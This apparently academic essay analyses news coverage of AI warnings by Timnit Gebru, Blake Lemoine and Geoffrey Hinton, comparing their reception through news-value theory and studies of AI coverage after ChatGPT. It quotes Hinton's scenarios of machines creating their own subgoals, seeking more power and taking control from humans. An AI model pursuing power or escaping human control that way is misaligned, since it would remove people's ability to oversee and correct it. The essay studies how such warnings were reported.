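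Reporters treated the risks of language models as secondary, if they mentioned them at all. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy* listed immediate dangers such as bias and misleading information. An essay from *The Baffler*, excerpted in Harper's (2022), said machine-learning researchers saw the story as a distraction from the real problems with these systems.

Yet Lemoine's belief was an example of what Gebru and her co-authors had warned about when they argued that people supply the meaning in a language model's output. One of his early questions to LaMDA assumed that it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. According to *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), an academic critique of the affair, a prompt like that leads a model to produce the answers a sentient being would give, just as a different prompt can lead it to answer as Mount Everest. The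 *Post* also made the connection, noting in its subheading that AI ethicists had warned Google about machines that impersonate humans, and Tiku interviewed Mitchell. But the critique also found phrases in the *Post*'s article that treated LaMDA as a person, such as one saying that Lemoine had noticed the chatbot "talking about its rights and personhood".

Lemoine's claim was only loosely a warning, since the possible victim was the machine. His story arguably had exclusivity, surprise and entertainment, which Gebru's mostly lacked, while hers had bad news. Both stories featured conflict and the power elite because each involved a quarrel with Google.

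### The criticism after Hinton's resignation

Hinton's resignation from Google became public on 1 May 2023. The next day Jake Tapper of CNN asked whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. Tapper mistook Gebru for a man, and Hinton corrected him. According to CNN's transcript (2023), Hinton then said that the earlier critics had "rather different concerns" from his, and that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving the company. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

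Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, gave the reply that drew most on experience inside Google. She had organised employees there against a contract to build machine vision for military drones. She says the company forced her out in 2019, while Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, an interview from the week of Hinton's resignation, she called his media appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said Gebru, Mitchell and others had taken real risks much earlier in their careers, and Hinton had shown them no solidarity. She argued that senior colleagues who stay silent when a company punishes critics tacitly endorse the punishment.

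Whittaker also said that the people who had raised the earliest and most concrete concerns about AI were generally women, particularly Black women and other women of color. She found it notable who "seems easy to ignore", and described the attitude to Hinton as "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

Others said much the same that month. Mitchell was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade at Google, especially after Gebru's departure, according to Fortune (2023). The Daily Dot collected similar complaints from social media, including one that Hinton's concerns were "the very same" as those for which Google had pushed Gebru out. That complaint is hard to reconcile with his answer on CNN, which distinguished his concerns from hers. An opinion article in West Hawaii Today (2023) objected to his remark that he wanted to "blow the whistle", arguing that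 a real whistle-blower would tell the public what was happening inside Google.

The fullest version of the criticism appeared in *Rolling Stone* in August 2023. The article profiled Gebru, Buolamwini and three other women who had studied how automated systems harm people: Safiya Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Seeta Peña Gangadharan. It contrasted them with Hinton, whose warning had been on the front page of the *New York Times*. Hinton told the magazine that he had not dealt with Gebru at Google, and that he had decided not to comment publicly on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about it. He also stood by his view that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, although he said these were happening now and needed urgent attention.

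Part of this argument is over the word "existential," which Hinton uses for a danger to humanity as a whole. Whittaker applies it to harms that threaten the lives and livelihoods of particular people, and said she took Hinton's answer to mean that such harms were not existential to him. Rolling Stone likewise called the effect of worsening racism and sexism on real people an existential concern. The rest of the disagreement is about priorities, since Whittaker also thought the scenario of machines taking over was largely made up and distracted from the companies that control the technology.

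The critics are right that these women warned earlier and suffered more for it. Gebru spent the following months hiring lawyers and fending off stalkers, and lost weight from the stress. Hinton was 75 and left by his own choice. It is harder to say whether the women were heard less. "Ignored" does not describe the coverage of Gebru, since NPR, CNN and WIRED all reported her dismissal and *Time* put her on a list in 2022 with a tribute by Noble. Rolling Stone itself refers to the "media storm" that followed her firing. But the headlines of December 2020 do support the complaint that reporters paid more attention to the firing than to the warning. Without a count of both, we can't tell whether Hinton's resignation produced more articles than Gebru's departure.

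### Four explanations

If Hinton did draw more coverage, the reason could be his professional rank, his race and gender, the size of the harm he described, or when he gave his warning. The three cases differ in nearly all of these respects.

| | Gebru, December 2020 | Lemoine, June 2022 | Hinton, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional rank | Team co-leader, well known in AI ethics | Software engineer | Turing Award winner |
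| Race and gender | Black woman | White man | White man |
| Harm claimed | Bias, energy use, misleading text | Mistreatment of a program he thought sentient | Machines taking control from people |
| Date | Two years before ChatGPT | Five months before ChatGPT | Five months after ChatGPT |

Lemoine's case shows that a speaker doesn't need high rank to get wide coverage. He had the lowest standing of the three, yet reporters covered his claim for a week even though nearly every expert rejected it. Rank seems to have mattered more for how reporters treated the speaker. Google told the *Post* that Lemoine was a software engineer, not an ethicist. The MetaFilter user fight or flight (2022), who had introduced him as an ethicist in *I like to talk*, then suggested a correction. Gebru had respected colleagues who vouched for her on the first day.

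Lemoine's case also shows that a story does not need a catastrophe, since he did not say that LaMDA would hurt anybody. Surprise could evidently make up for some of the missing magnitude, as complementarity would predict. The size of the harm may still have mattered in Hinton's case. Gebru described smaller harms than Hinton did, but she also had a lower rank and spoke two and a half years earlier, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the harm's size.

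The effects of race and gender are the hardest to test. They did not keep Gebru out of the news, and in one sense they helped her get coverage, because reporters saw her as a Black woman in conflict with a company already facing complaints about how it treated women and people of color. But they may have changed what the stories were about, by making it easier to write about diversity than about language models. Lemoine was not taken seriously either, so being a white man was not enough to get a respectful hearing. But his claim was much weaker than Gebru's, so we can infer little from his case about how reporters would have treated a white man with her paper.

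Comparing Gebru with Hinton does not settle whether race and gender affected their coverage, because he outranked her by so much. A fair test would need a Black woman with Hinton's standing, and there was none among the founders of deep learning. Even that test could understate the effect, because rank depends partly on who gets the chance to acquire it. Gebru recalls seeing four or five Black people at conferences of five to seven thousand. If race and gender affect who becomes eminent, and journalists turn to eminent people, then race and gender affect coverage through rank. Women are also a small minority of the AI experts journalists quote.

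Gebru's and Lemoine's warnings both came before the launch of ChatGPT, so the launch cannot explain any difference in their coverage. It could explain much of the difference between the coverage either of them received and Hinton's. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines articles mentioning AI from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Some sites had hardly covered AI before the launch. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles came from the earlier period.

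They also used a program to label the kinds of situation each sentence about AI described. The label for warnings, which depended almost entirely on forms of the verb "to warn", appeared 37 times in the first half-year and 845 times in the second, nearly 23 times as often. The total number of labels grew about 7.6-fold because there was more text about AI, and the share that were warnings tripled (7.6 × 3 ≈ 23). Lemoine spoke at the start of the first half-year and Hinton in the last month of the second.

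These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the extra coverage of Hinton, because the program counted his own warnings, which helped to produce the rise. Ryazanov and colleagues also left out sites that require a subscription, including the *New York Times*, which had published the front-page article on Hinton, and the *Washington Post*, which had published the first report on Lemoine.

Coverage of Gebru after ChatGPT's launch allows a rough comparison with 2020. On 22 May 2023 Fortune (2023) presented her as one of many voices calling for urgent regulation of AI and mentioned the end of her job at Google as background. Rolling Stone explained her paper at length before detailing her departure. The paper had not changed since 2020, but reporters were now more interested in what it said. ChatGPT had made language models familiar by then, but Hinton's resignation had also given reporters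 a reason to go back to people who had warned before him. Gebru's case doesn't show how much each contributed.

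## Hinton's warning on CBS in March 2023, before he resigned

Gebru spoke before both the release of ChatGPT and Hinton's resignation, so her case cannot separate their effects. A warning that Hinton gave between the two events allows a closer comparison. On 25 March 2023, almost four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the American network CBS broadcast an interview in which he said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. He still worked for Google, and his resignation became public five weeks later.

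### The exchange

Brook Silva-Braga of CBS News recorded the interview on 1 March at the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre that Hinton had helped found, according to a video description that the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted. In the full recording, Silva-Braga led up to the subject of extinction gradually, first asking how soon AI might match people in all areas. Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected this to take 20 to 50 years, but he now thought it might take 20 or less and would not completely rule out five.

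Silva-Braga then asked whether Hinton shared the worry that a machine much smarter than people could be dangerous because nobody knows what it would do. He said he did "a bit", but turned to politics. He was not confident that President Putin would use AI to help people, and thought Putin would use autonomous weapons as soon as he had them.

Nearly 28 minutes into the recording, Silva-Braga asked Hinton for the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity", telling him he could laugh it off or decline to answer. Hinton said the chance was somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and laughed. Then he said it was not inconceivable and that this was all he would say. But he added that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it did not happen, but that the political system needed everybody to be sensible.

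One of the technology's inventors had said on the record that it might kill everyone, but the whole exchange is milder than the two words that other outlets later quoted. Hinton did not raise the subject, refused to put a useful number on the risk, and seemed at least as worried about governments as about machines acting on their own. He sounded as if he had only recently begun to worry, and he later described himself to The New Yorker as "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks".

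### A profile with a warning near the end

CBS (2023) introduced Hinton as a man who had championed machine learning decades before it became mainstream, and promised a conversation about the past, present and future of AI. The interview aired on *CBS Saturday Morning*, a two-hour weekend programme. A copy of the video description for CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" talks impact and potential of new AI* describes the programme as a mix of news and "profiles of leading figures in culture and the arts".

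The written version, CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" weighs in on the past and potential of AI* (2023), is also mostly a profile. It opens with chatbots that can pass the bar exam and then recounts Hinton's career, including the years when other researchers thought his work was nonsense. The first dangers it mentions are faked videos and lost jobs. Nick Frosst, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded the AI company Cohere, then plays down the idea of a "Terminator"-style machine. Hinton's remark about extinction comes near the end, and the next sentence says he saw a bigger issue in the power AI could give a handful of companies or governments.

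Neither CBS headline mentions danger, and neither does the one-line summary on the CBS News site, which says only that Hinton works with Google and began his research more than 40 years ago. The local station News On 6 republished the written report the same morning under the same headline. Three days later, the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023) quoted Hinton comparing AI to electricity and the wheel, but left out his remark about extinction. The university had little reason to publicize its best-known computer scientist's view that his invention could end the human race, but CBS had no similar reason to leave the danger out of its headlines and summary.

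Hinton's warning, like Hawking's in 2014, came up in a conversation about something else. The BBC based its headline on Hawking's warning, and outlets that copied the BBC's opening paragraphs spread it. CBS's opening paragraphs were about Hinton's distinguished career, so any outlet that copied them would have left out his warning.

Hinton's interview gets about four points on the ten-value list that gave Hawking's four or five. The warning was bad news of great magnitude, it followed months of stories about chatbots, and it was surprising coming from an inventor. The only point it clearly lacked was celebrity. A difference of one point at most can hardly explain such different treatment, unless celebrity counts for much more than the other values. The editors at CBS may also not have seen the remark as the story. Silva-Braga had recorded it before OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to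 the model behind the first ChatGPT, when few journalists were asking about extinction.

Some outlets did report the remark. The technology site BGR put it in a headline, *AI Pioneer Admits There Is A Small Chance AI Leads To Humanity's Extinction*, although Hinton had not called the chance small. BGR began its story with the call by Elon Musk and others for a pause in AI development, which reached the news a few days after the broadcast and gave outlets a reason to report the remark that they had lacked on the day. The progressive news site Common Dreams used it as a supporting quotation in a story about the 2023 AI Index, an annual report on the industry, alongside a survey in which 36 per cent of researchers worried that AI decisions could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe".

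Nobody seems to have published a count of the articles about the CBS interview, or a comparable count for the May warning. The belief that the second warning drew far more attention therefore rests on how individual outlets treated the two. CBS left the March warning out of its headlines, while the *New York Times* put the May one on its front page.

News outlets also repeated the March remark in May. Deseret News quoted it on 3 May as background to Hinton's departure from Google. The Peak's newsletter item *The 'Godfather of AI' has some regrets* used it as the worst case in a story that otherwise relied on the *New York Times*. Reporters found more use for the remark once his departure gave them a bigger story.

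### How far ChatGPT had changed the news

ChatGPT is the obvious alternative explanation for the attention Hinton received in 2023. A study of 18 news sites by Ryazanov and colleagues is the best measure of ChatGPT's effect on the press.

They searched Google for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Machine Learning" on each site, covering 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, and found 15,539 articles. After removing duplicates, articles in other languages and pages that did not mention AI in their main text, they had 5,846 articles containing 49,120 sentences about AI.

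According to the abstract, media attention rose tenfold, but the text gives a more than sixfold rise in the number of articles. The monthly averages of 132 before the launch and 842 after it match the text (842 ÷ 132 ≈ 6.4). The text does give growth of about tenfold for the five Indian sites. Even the lower figure may be somewhat too high, because Ryazanov and colleagues mention signs that Google gives more weight to recent pages, which would make the earlier half-year seem to have fewer articles than it did.

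Danger also became a more common topic in the news. The share of warnings tripled, but that label depends on a single verb. For a broader measure, Ryazanov and colleagues chose 19 labels connected with danger, including risk, attack, theft, weapons and catastrophe. The share of articles with at least one of these rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Based on the monthly averages, that is about 50 such articles a month before the launch and about 377 after. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been about 317, so most of the increase came from the greater volume of AI news.

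The share may have risen partly because articles mentioned AI about a third more often after the launch, which gave them more chances to contain a word about danger. But danger labels also rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of all labels, and this measure does not depend on how often each article mentions AI.

A word such as "attack" can appear in a sentence about AI stopping one, so two coders read 400 of the sentences with danger labels, half from before the launch and half from after. One coder found that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other found 31 and 67.5 per cent. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change mainly to particular abuses such as fraud, and also to vague threats with no stated cause, whose share roughly doubled.

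There is less sign that ChatGPT made journalists more interested in Hinton's particular subject. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, were about 1.9 per cent of the total in both halves of the year. Their number rose from 15 to 100 only because there was more AI news. This is a narrow test, since a reporter can write about extinction without using the term.

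The launch may also have helped Hinton by leading reporters to quote experts more often. Labels for someone making a statement rose from about 2.5 to 3.5 per cent of the total, and Ryazanov and colleagues think this was because reporters were quoting more experts and other speakers. Reporters who suddenly had to write about language models needed someone to explain them, and Hinton was an elite source whose work lay behind the technology. Some of the rise came from chatbots, however, because the program also applied the label when an article quoted one.

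### 2014, March 2023 and May 2023

These figures suggest that ChatGPT explains part of the difference between Hawking's time and Hinton's. An outlet that published six times as much about AI had six times as much coverage in which a warning could appear, even if its editors were no more interested in warnings than before. Some of the growth came before ChatGPT. Earlier research that Ryazanov and colleagues review found a large increase starting around 2014 to 2016. In one of those studies, about 40 per cent of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from the final year. Coverage therefore probably differed more between 2014 and 2023 than between the two halves of Ryazanov and colleagues' study.

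ChatGPT's launch cannot by itself explain why Hinton drew more coverage in May than in March, because it came before both. Interest in AI could have kept growing during those five weeks, so some of the extra attention in May might be a delayed effect of the launch. But to account for the whole change, interest would have had to grow fast enough in that time to make front-page news of what had been a remark near the end of a profile.

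The published averages each cover half a year, so they cannot show what changed between the two dates. The underlying data might, because Ryazanov and colleagues kept the full text and publication time of every article and offered to share them on request. A researcher could count the articles that name Hinton in the weeks after 25 March and after 1 May, then divide each count by the total number of AI articles from the same weeks to correct for any general growth in AI news. The counts would still omit the *New York Times*, but they would include much of other outlets' coverage of the newspaper's story.

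### What else had changed by May

Hinton's language was stronger in May. NewsBusters' *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Doubles Down on AI's Threat to Humanity* (2023) reported that he told an MIT Technology Review conference it was "quite conceivable" that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023), he said he had suddenly changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Charles's *Ex-Google Researcher Dubbed 'The Godfather of AI' Issues Strong Warning About Its Dangers* quoted him on how far off he had once thought such machines were. Deseret News used a remark about control from his interview with the radio programme *The World*.

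| Subject | March, on CBS | May | Source for May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | "not inconceivable" | "quite conceivable" | NewsBusters |
| Timing | 20 years or less, where he had once expected 20 to 50 | No longer 30 to 50 years or more | Charles |
| Control | "We have to think hard about how you control that" | "it's not clear we're going to be able to control it" | Deseret News |
| Change of mind | "Until quite recently" | "I have suddenly switched my views" | Fortune |

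The difference is real but smaller than the difference in coverage. He was more specific about timing in March. Editors could also have reported his change of mind then, since CBS said that he had once agreed with Frosst but was now more cautious. He made the conference remark after the *New York Times* had broken the news of his resignation, so it could have prolonged the coverage but not started it.

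The outlet may matter more. Journalists find many of their stories in other newspapers, and far more of them read the front page of the *New York Times* than watch television on a Saturday morning. Hinton returned to *CBS Saturday Morning* in April 2025, and this time other outlets led with the danger. *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, presented the interview as a warning that AI could take control of humans. The technology site TechSpot reported his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would. So an interview on this programme could make news elsewhere. But by 2025 Hinton was much better known, had shared a Nobel Prize and was willing to give a number, so the later interview does not show how much the choice of outlet reduced coverage of his warning in 2023.

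The open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development also came between the two warnings. WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*, another version of the Associated Press story, mentioned the letter's more than 1,000 signatories to show that he was not alone. In Harcup and O'Neill's terms, his March warning was a follow-up to stories about chatbots, and his May warning was also a follow-up to a public argument about whether to stop building them. Yet the letter did not by itself make the March remark a big story, even though the remark was available to reporters throughout April and BGR had already connected it to the letter. Reporters may have thought the interview too old by then, in which case a new statement from Hinton might have drawn more coverage even if he had stayed at Google.

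The remaining difference is his resignation, which editors put in their first headlines. Ben Lazarus of *The Spectator* was ten minutes away from interviewing Hinton when the *New York Times* published the news. Lazarus must have arranged the interview beforehand, though he may have known the news was coming. Hinton told him that he had not slept properly for months, and that AI was like aliens who had landed without people quite noticing because they spoke such good English. The magazine still titled the interview *The godfather of AI: why I left Google* (Lazarus, 2023).

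A week later, at least one outlet had shifted its emphasis. *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat than climate change* (Daniel, 2023) led with the warning and mentioned that Hinton had left Google so he could speak freely. His departure seems to have brought his warning into the headlines, whereas Gebru's had mostly kept hers out of them. The letter was still recent news in May and may also have helped. Bengio's warnings in 2023 are a better test of the letter's effect, because he signed it and did not resign from anything.

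## Hinton's resignation from Google in May 2023

Hinton's resignation became public on Monday 1 May 2023, in a *New York Times* article by the technology reporter Cade Metz headlined "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". According to Metz, Hinton had given Google notice in April. On Thursday 27 April he spoke by telephone to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but he would not tell Metz what they had discussed. Metz interviewed him that same week at his home in Toronto, and the newspaper sent a photographer. The *Times* had several days to prepare a story that few other newsrooms could have known about.

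### An article about a change of mind

Metz began by describing Hinton as a man who had nurtured the technology behind chatbots for half a century and now feared it. He called Hinton's journey "from A.I. groundbreaker to doomsayer" a remarkable moment for the industry. Metz wrote that when people used to ask Hinton why he worked on something potentially dangerous, Hinton would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb, as saying that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. Metz ended by noting that Hinton no longer says this.

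Hinton's immediate concern was that false photographs, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person could no longer tell what was true. He next raised the threat to the jobs of people such as paralegals, personal assistants and translators, and only then the threat to humanity. He feared that future systems, which often learn unexpected behaviour from their data, would become dangerous as people let them write and run their own computer code. He expected the competition between Google and Microsoft to grow into a global race that only global regulation could stop. But he thought such regulation might be impossible because, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody could know who was working on the technology in secret.

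Hinton's fear for humanity therefore came late in the article, as it had in CBS's written profile in March. But Metz opened with Hinton leaving Google so that he could speak about the dangers of AI, rather than with chatbots and his distinguished career, as CBS had, so a newsroom that copied only Metz's first few paragraphs would still have published a warning.

### Monday's follow-ups

Fortune had its own version online by 1.55 p.m. New York time. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, took Hinton's words from Metz's article and the CBS interview. She covered faked content, lost jobs and the difficulty of controlling AI, but did not mention a threat to humanity. But the technology site Neowin reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) that Hinton thought AI might one day "get rid of humanity itself".

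Neowin also reproduced a tweet Hinton had posted that day. He complained that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". Hinton wrote that he had actually left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly".

Metz wrote that Hinton had quit "so he can freely speak out about the risks of A.I." He did not write that Hinton had left in order to criticise Google, but readers could easily draw that conclusion, to which Hinton objected. Metz introduced the resignation straight after a sentence about critics who accuse the big technology companies of racing towards danger, and he reported that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

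Hinton also praised Google more warmly in the tweet than Metz had reported. In the article, Hinton said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, but was now racing to release chatbots because Microsoft had added one to its search engine. Prakash repeated the praise without mentioning that it applied only until the previous year.

Other details changed as outlets retold the story. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* dated Hinton's notice to March, but Metz's article, published on 1 May, dated it to "last month", meaning April. Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* credited the *Times* with reporting the story first and described the job as part-time, which makes the departure sound less dramatic.

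Google did not argue with Hinton. Jeff Dean, by then its chief scientist, told Prakash that Hinton had made "foundational breakthroughs" and that the company appreciated his decade of contributions. In 2020 Dean had publicly faulted Gebru's paper, and reporters could contrast her account of her departure with Google's. They had no such dispute to report in 2023, so further stories had to come mainly from what Hinton said next.

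### Tuesday's interviews

Hinton's interviews gave journalists plenty of material. On Tuesday 2 May, the BBC and MIT Technology Review published interviews with him, and Jake Tapper interviewed him on CNN. Taylor (2023) combined the BBC and MIT Technology Review interviews in a Fortune article, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*. In that scenario, a leader such as Vladimir Putin might let robots create their own subgoals, and the robots might then decide they needed more power.

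Taylor also reported that Hinton now thought machines might overtake people because many copies of the same digital system can learn separately and instantly share what they learn. Hinton compared this to 10,000 people all automatically knowing whatever any one of them had learned.

Within a day, Fortune's headlines had moved from Hinton leaving Google over the misuse of AI to machines that might seek power for themselves. After Gebru's departure, most reporters had kept writing about how she left. Hinton probably benefited from having no dispute with Google, since he could spend his interviews on AI itself. His CNN interview was a partial exception, because Tapper asked him about Gebru and his answer started a separate argument about whose warnings get heard.

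The Associated Press, a news agency whose reports many other outlets reprint, also covered the story on Tuesday. Hinton did not immediately respond to its request for comment, so Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) quotes his interviews with the BBC and MIT Technology Review instead. Google confirmed to the agency that he had retired. The agency also quoted Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. Both were more concerned with harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud and job loss. Nelson had spoken to the agency in April, before the resignation was public, so it already had some material for a story about AI's dangers when Hinton's departure gave it a timely reason to publish one.

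The story opens by saying that raising the alarm about AI had become "a popular pastime", and names Elon Musk, the left-wing intellectual Noam Chomsky and the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger as examples. But the agency wrote that the concerns of insiders in AI research were "attracting particular attention". This is unusually direct evidence, because the people describing what drew attention also helped decide it. The agency gave no figures, though, and its story added to the attention it described.

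"Insider" here could mean an expert, whom Hawking's critics could not have accused of speaking outside his field, or a member of a group who has turned against it. Hinton was both, so it is impossible to tell from his case alone which reporters found more interesting.

The headlines on the stories by Metz, Prakash, Taylor, the Associated Press, Neowin, Popular Science, Smithsonian magazine and The Batch, a newsletter about AI, all call Hinton a "godfather" of AI. Six of the eight mention that he left Google, and none mentions his praise for the company. Two, Prakash's and The Batch's *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, also refer to his statement that part of him regretted his life's work. The sample is small and unsystematic, but it suggests that his departure mattered more to editors than the nickname, which CBS had already used in its headlines in March.

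### The reporter's part

Metz had been writing about Hinton for years. Hinton is a central figure in Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of how neural networks moved from university laboratories into companies such as Google and Facebook. Metz therefore already knew why the resignation mattered, and Hinton had good reason to think Metz would understand him, although Hinton then disliked part of the resulting article.

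Metz had Hinton's resignation to report, which Silva-Braga did not have in March when he recorded a long interview with Hinton for CBS and asked him about extinction. Both reporters had good access to Hinton. Metz's experience does not explain why this story did so much better than earlier ones, since he had also co-written *Times* reports on Gebru's dismissal in 2020 and on Google's suspension of Lemoine in 2022.

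Other outlets would probably have reported the resignation within days if Metz had not. The BBC, MIT Technology Review and CNN each interviewed Hinton within about a day of the *Times* article, and *The Spectator* had already arranged an interview. Metz probably influenced how the story was told more than whether it appeared. Prakash, Neowin and Popular Science all relied on his interview, so they used the quotations he had chosen.

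### Criticism from one's own side

Harcup and O'Neill's list of news values does not easily explain why the resignation made such a difference. The CBS interview in March might score five points on the fifteen-value version of the list, for bad news, magnitude, surprise, follow-up and exclusivity. Metz's article gets the same five points and a sixth for the power elite, because the story was now partly about Google. A coder who counted a friendly departure as a split could add a seventh for conflict. That difference of one or two points is small given how differently the two stories were treated.

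Research on defection stories may explain more of the coverage. The political scientists Matthew Baum and Tim Groeling have studied these stories in American politics, where it is easy to tell which side a speaker is on. Their *Shot by the Messenger* (2008) divides politicians' judgements of the parties into four types: praise for their own party, attacks on their own party, praise for the other party and attacks on the other party.

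Politicians prefer to supply the first two, since both help their party to win elections. Journalists want something different. Baum and Groeling (2007), in a working paper, attribute this to professional incentives and norms that journalists hold in common. They describe four preferences:

- Novelty: journalists prefer statements that are new or unexpected. A senator who praises a president of the same party is doing what everyone expects.
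- Conflict: journalists prefer disagreement to harmony.
- Balance: journalists try to include both sides of an argument where they can.
- Authority: journalists prefer speakers with power or high standing, whose views are more likely to affect what happens.

Only novelty and conflict depend directly on the type of message. For a Republican president, they work out as follows:

| Type of message | Example | Novel? | Conflict? |
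|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for own party | A Republican senator praises the president | No | No |
| Attack on other party | A Democratic senator attacks the president | No | Yes |
| Praise for other party | A Democratic senator praises the president | Yes | No |
| Attack on own party | A Republican senator attacks the president | Yes | Yes |

An attack on one's own party is the only type that has both. It can also help with balance, because a reporter who has quoted the president needs someone to disagree with him. If the president's party controls Congress, its members also have authority, since they can block what he wants to do. Baum and Groeling conclude that when such attacks are available, media demand "virtually ensures" that they will be covered.

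An attack of this kind is also a costly statement, one that appears to damage the speaker's own interests or side. Baum and Groeling take the idea from the economist Michael Spence. People tend to believe costly statements more readily than "cheap talk", which does the speaker no harm. Praise for the other party can be costly too. Joseph Lieberman, a Democratic senator who supported President George W. Bush over the war in Iraq, lost his party's primary in Connecticut in August 2006. Baum and Groeling think he lost largely because of that support.

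### What politicians said and what the news aired

In *Crossing the Water's Edge*, Baum and Groeling (2008) examined coverage of all major American uses of military force from 1979 to 2003. Presidents often become more popular at the start of a foreign crisis, and the usual explanation is that other politicians hold back criticism. Baum and Groeling thought that journalists' selection of stories might matter more than what politicians said. They coded every judgement of the president and the executive branch that members of Congress made on the three main networks' evening news in the 60 days centred on the start of each military action. They report strong support for their theory.

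However, evening news broadcasts, like newspaper archives, don't show what journalists left out. American networks interview politicians at length on Sunday mornings, and their evening programmes can use short extracts. For *Journalists' Incentives and Media Coverage of Elite Foreign Policy Evaluations*, Groeling and Baum (2009) collected all the interviews with members of Congress on the networks' Sunday political programmes between 1980 and 2003. They compared the comments the evening news used with those it left out, both just after major uses of force and in ordinary periods.

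They found that the evening news heavily over-represented criticism of the president by his own party and under-represented support for him. For example, if such criticism made up a tenth of all the comments on Sunday but three-tenths of those used on the evening news, the selection would have tripled its share. A study of the evening news alone would have found the three-tenths but could not have shown that journalists had favoured this kind of comment.

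The study shows that journalists selected from a known set of statements, but that set is not a complete record of what they could have used. Producers choose the guests on Sunday programmes, and interviewers may press those guests to disagree with their party. Journalists may also have good reason to favour criticism from the president's own party, since a president who is losing his own senators may be about to lose a vote.

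In *When Politicians Attack* (2010), Groeling argues that commonly held norms of newsworthiness lead reporters to feature disputes inside the governing party even when they don't dislike the president. By the same reasoning, reporters could cover Hinton without being hostile to Google or to AI.

### Which side Hinton left

Applying this research to Hinton requires first deciding which side he was on. He belonged to at least two, as a Google employee and as a founder of the field that the whole AI industry depended on.

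If Google was Hinton's side, he mostly praised his own side. Baum and Groeling's theory implies that editors would have little interest in such praise, because it is neither novel nor a source of conflict. This fits the headlines, which left the praise out, although Taylor, the Associated Press and Neowin all reported it further down. But a lack of interest in the praise does not explain why editors wanted the story.

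Hinton's departure looks much more like a defection if the side he left was the AI industry. He said that companies should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them. This went against what the companies were doing, and few people of his standing had said it. His Turing Award gave him authority. Metz provided some balance by quoting Dean and reporting that many other experts, including many of Hinton's students and colleagues, considered the threat hypothetical. Popular Science described Hinton as leaving so that he could criticise "the industry he helped create" more freely. Hinton's correction did not affect this version of the story, because he denied only that he had left to criticise Google.

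The analogy is weaker on personal sacrifice. Hinton was 75 and told MIT Technology Review that he was "too old to do technical work", as The Batch reported in *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*. He did not give up much by leaving a part-time job that he might soon have left anyway, particularly compared with what Gebru went through. He also leaked nothing. Insiders who release documents give reporters new facts to check, but Hinton offered opinions and explanations, and refused to discuss his conversation with Pichai.

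Resigning also meant that Hinton risked less by giving later warnings. A politician who attacks a party after leaving it is no longer attacking his own side, and by 1 May Hinton no longer had an employer to embarrass. His March warning better fits the definition of a costly statement, since he told CBS that AI might wipe out humanity while he still worked for Google. If reporters were responding to how much Hinton risked by speaking, the March warning should have received more coverage than the May one, but nothing suggests that it did.

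Perhaps reporters were responding to what looked like a sacrifice. A resignation is easy to see and to put in a headline, and a reporter does not have to work out how a remark might affect the speaker's interests. Hinton seems to have thought about credibility in a similar way. He told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to mention many good things about Google, but that his comments would be "much more credible if I'm not at Google anymore". In Baum and Groeling's terms, an employee's praise for Google would have been cheap talk.

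Another insider, Eric Horvitz, had warned about AI in April without leaving his job. He and 18 other current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, signed a letter about the risks. Horvitz, who had studied the *New York Times*'s AI coverage with Ethan Fast, was now the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. The company was putting OpenAI's technology into many of its products, so he was arguably criticising his own industry while still part of it. Metz's article gives the letter one paragraph, as background. The comparison with Hinton is rough, because Horvitz signed as one of a group and few newspaper readers would have known his name. But it suggests that criticism from inside the industry needed something more, such as a famous speaker or a personal break with an employer, to become a major story.

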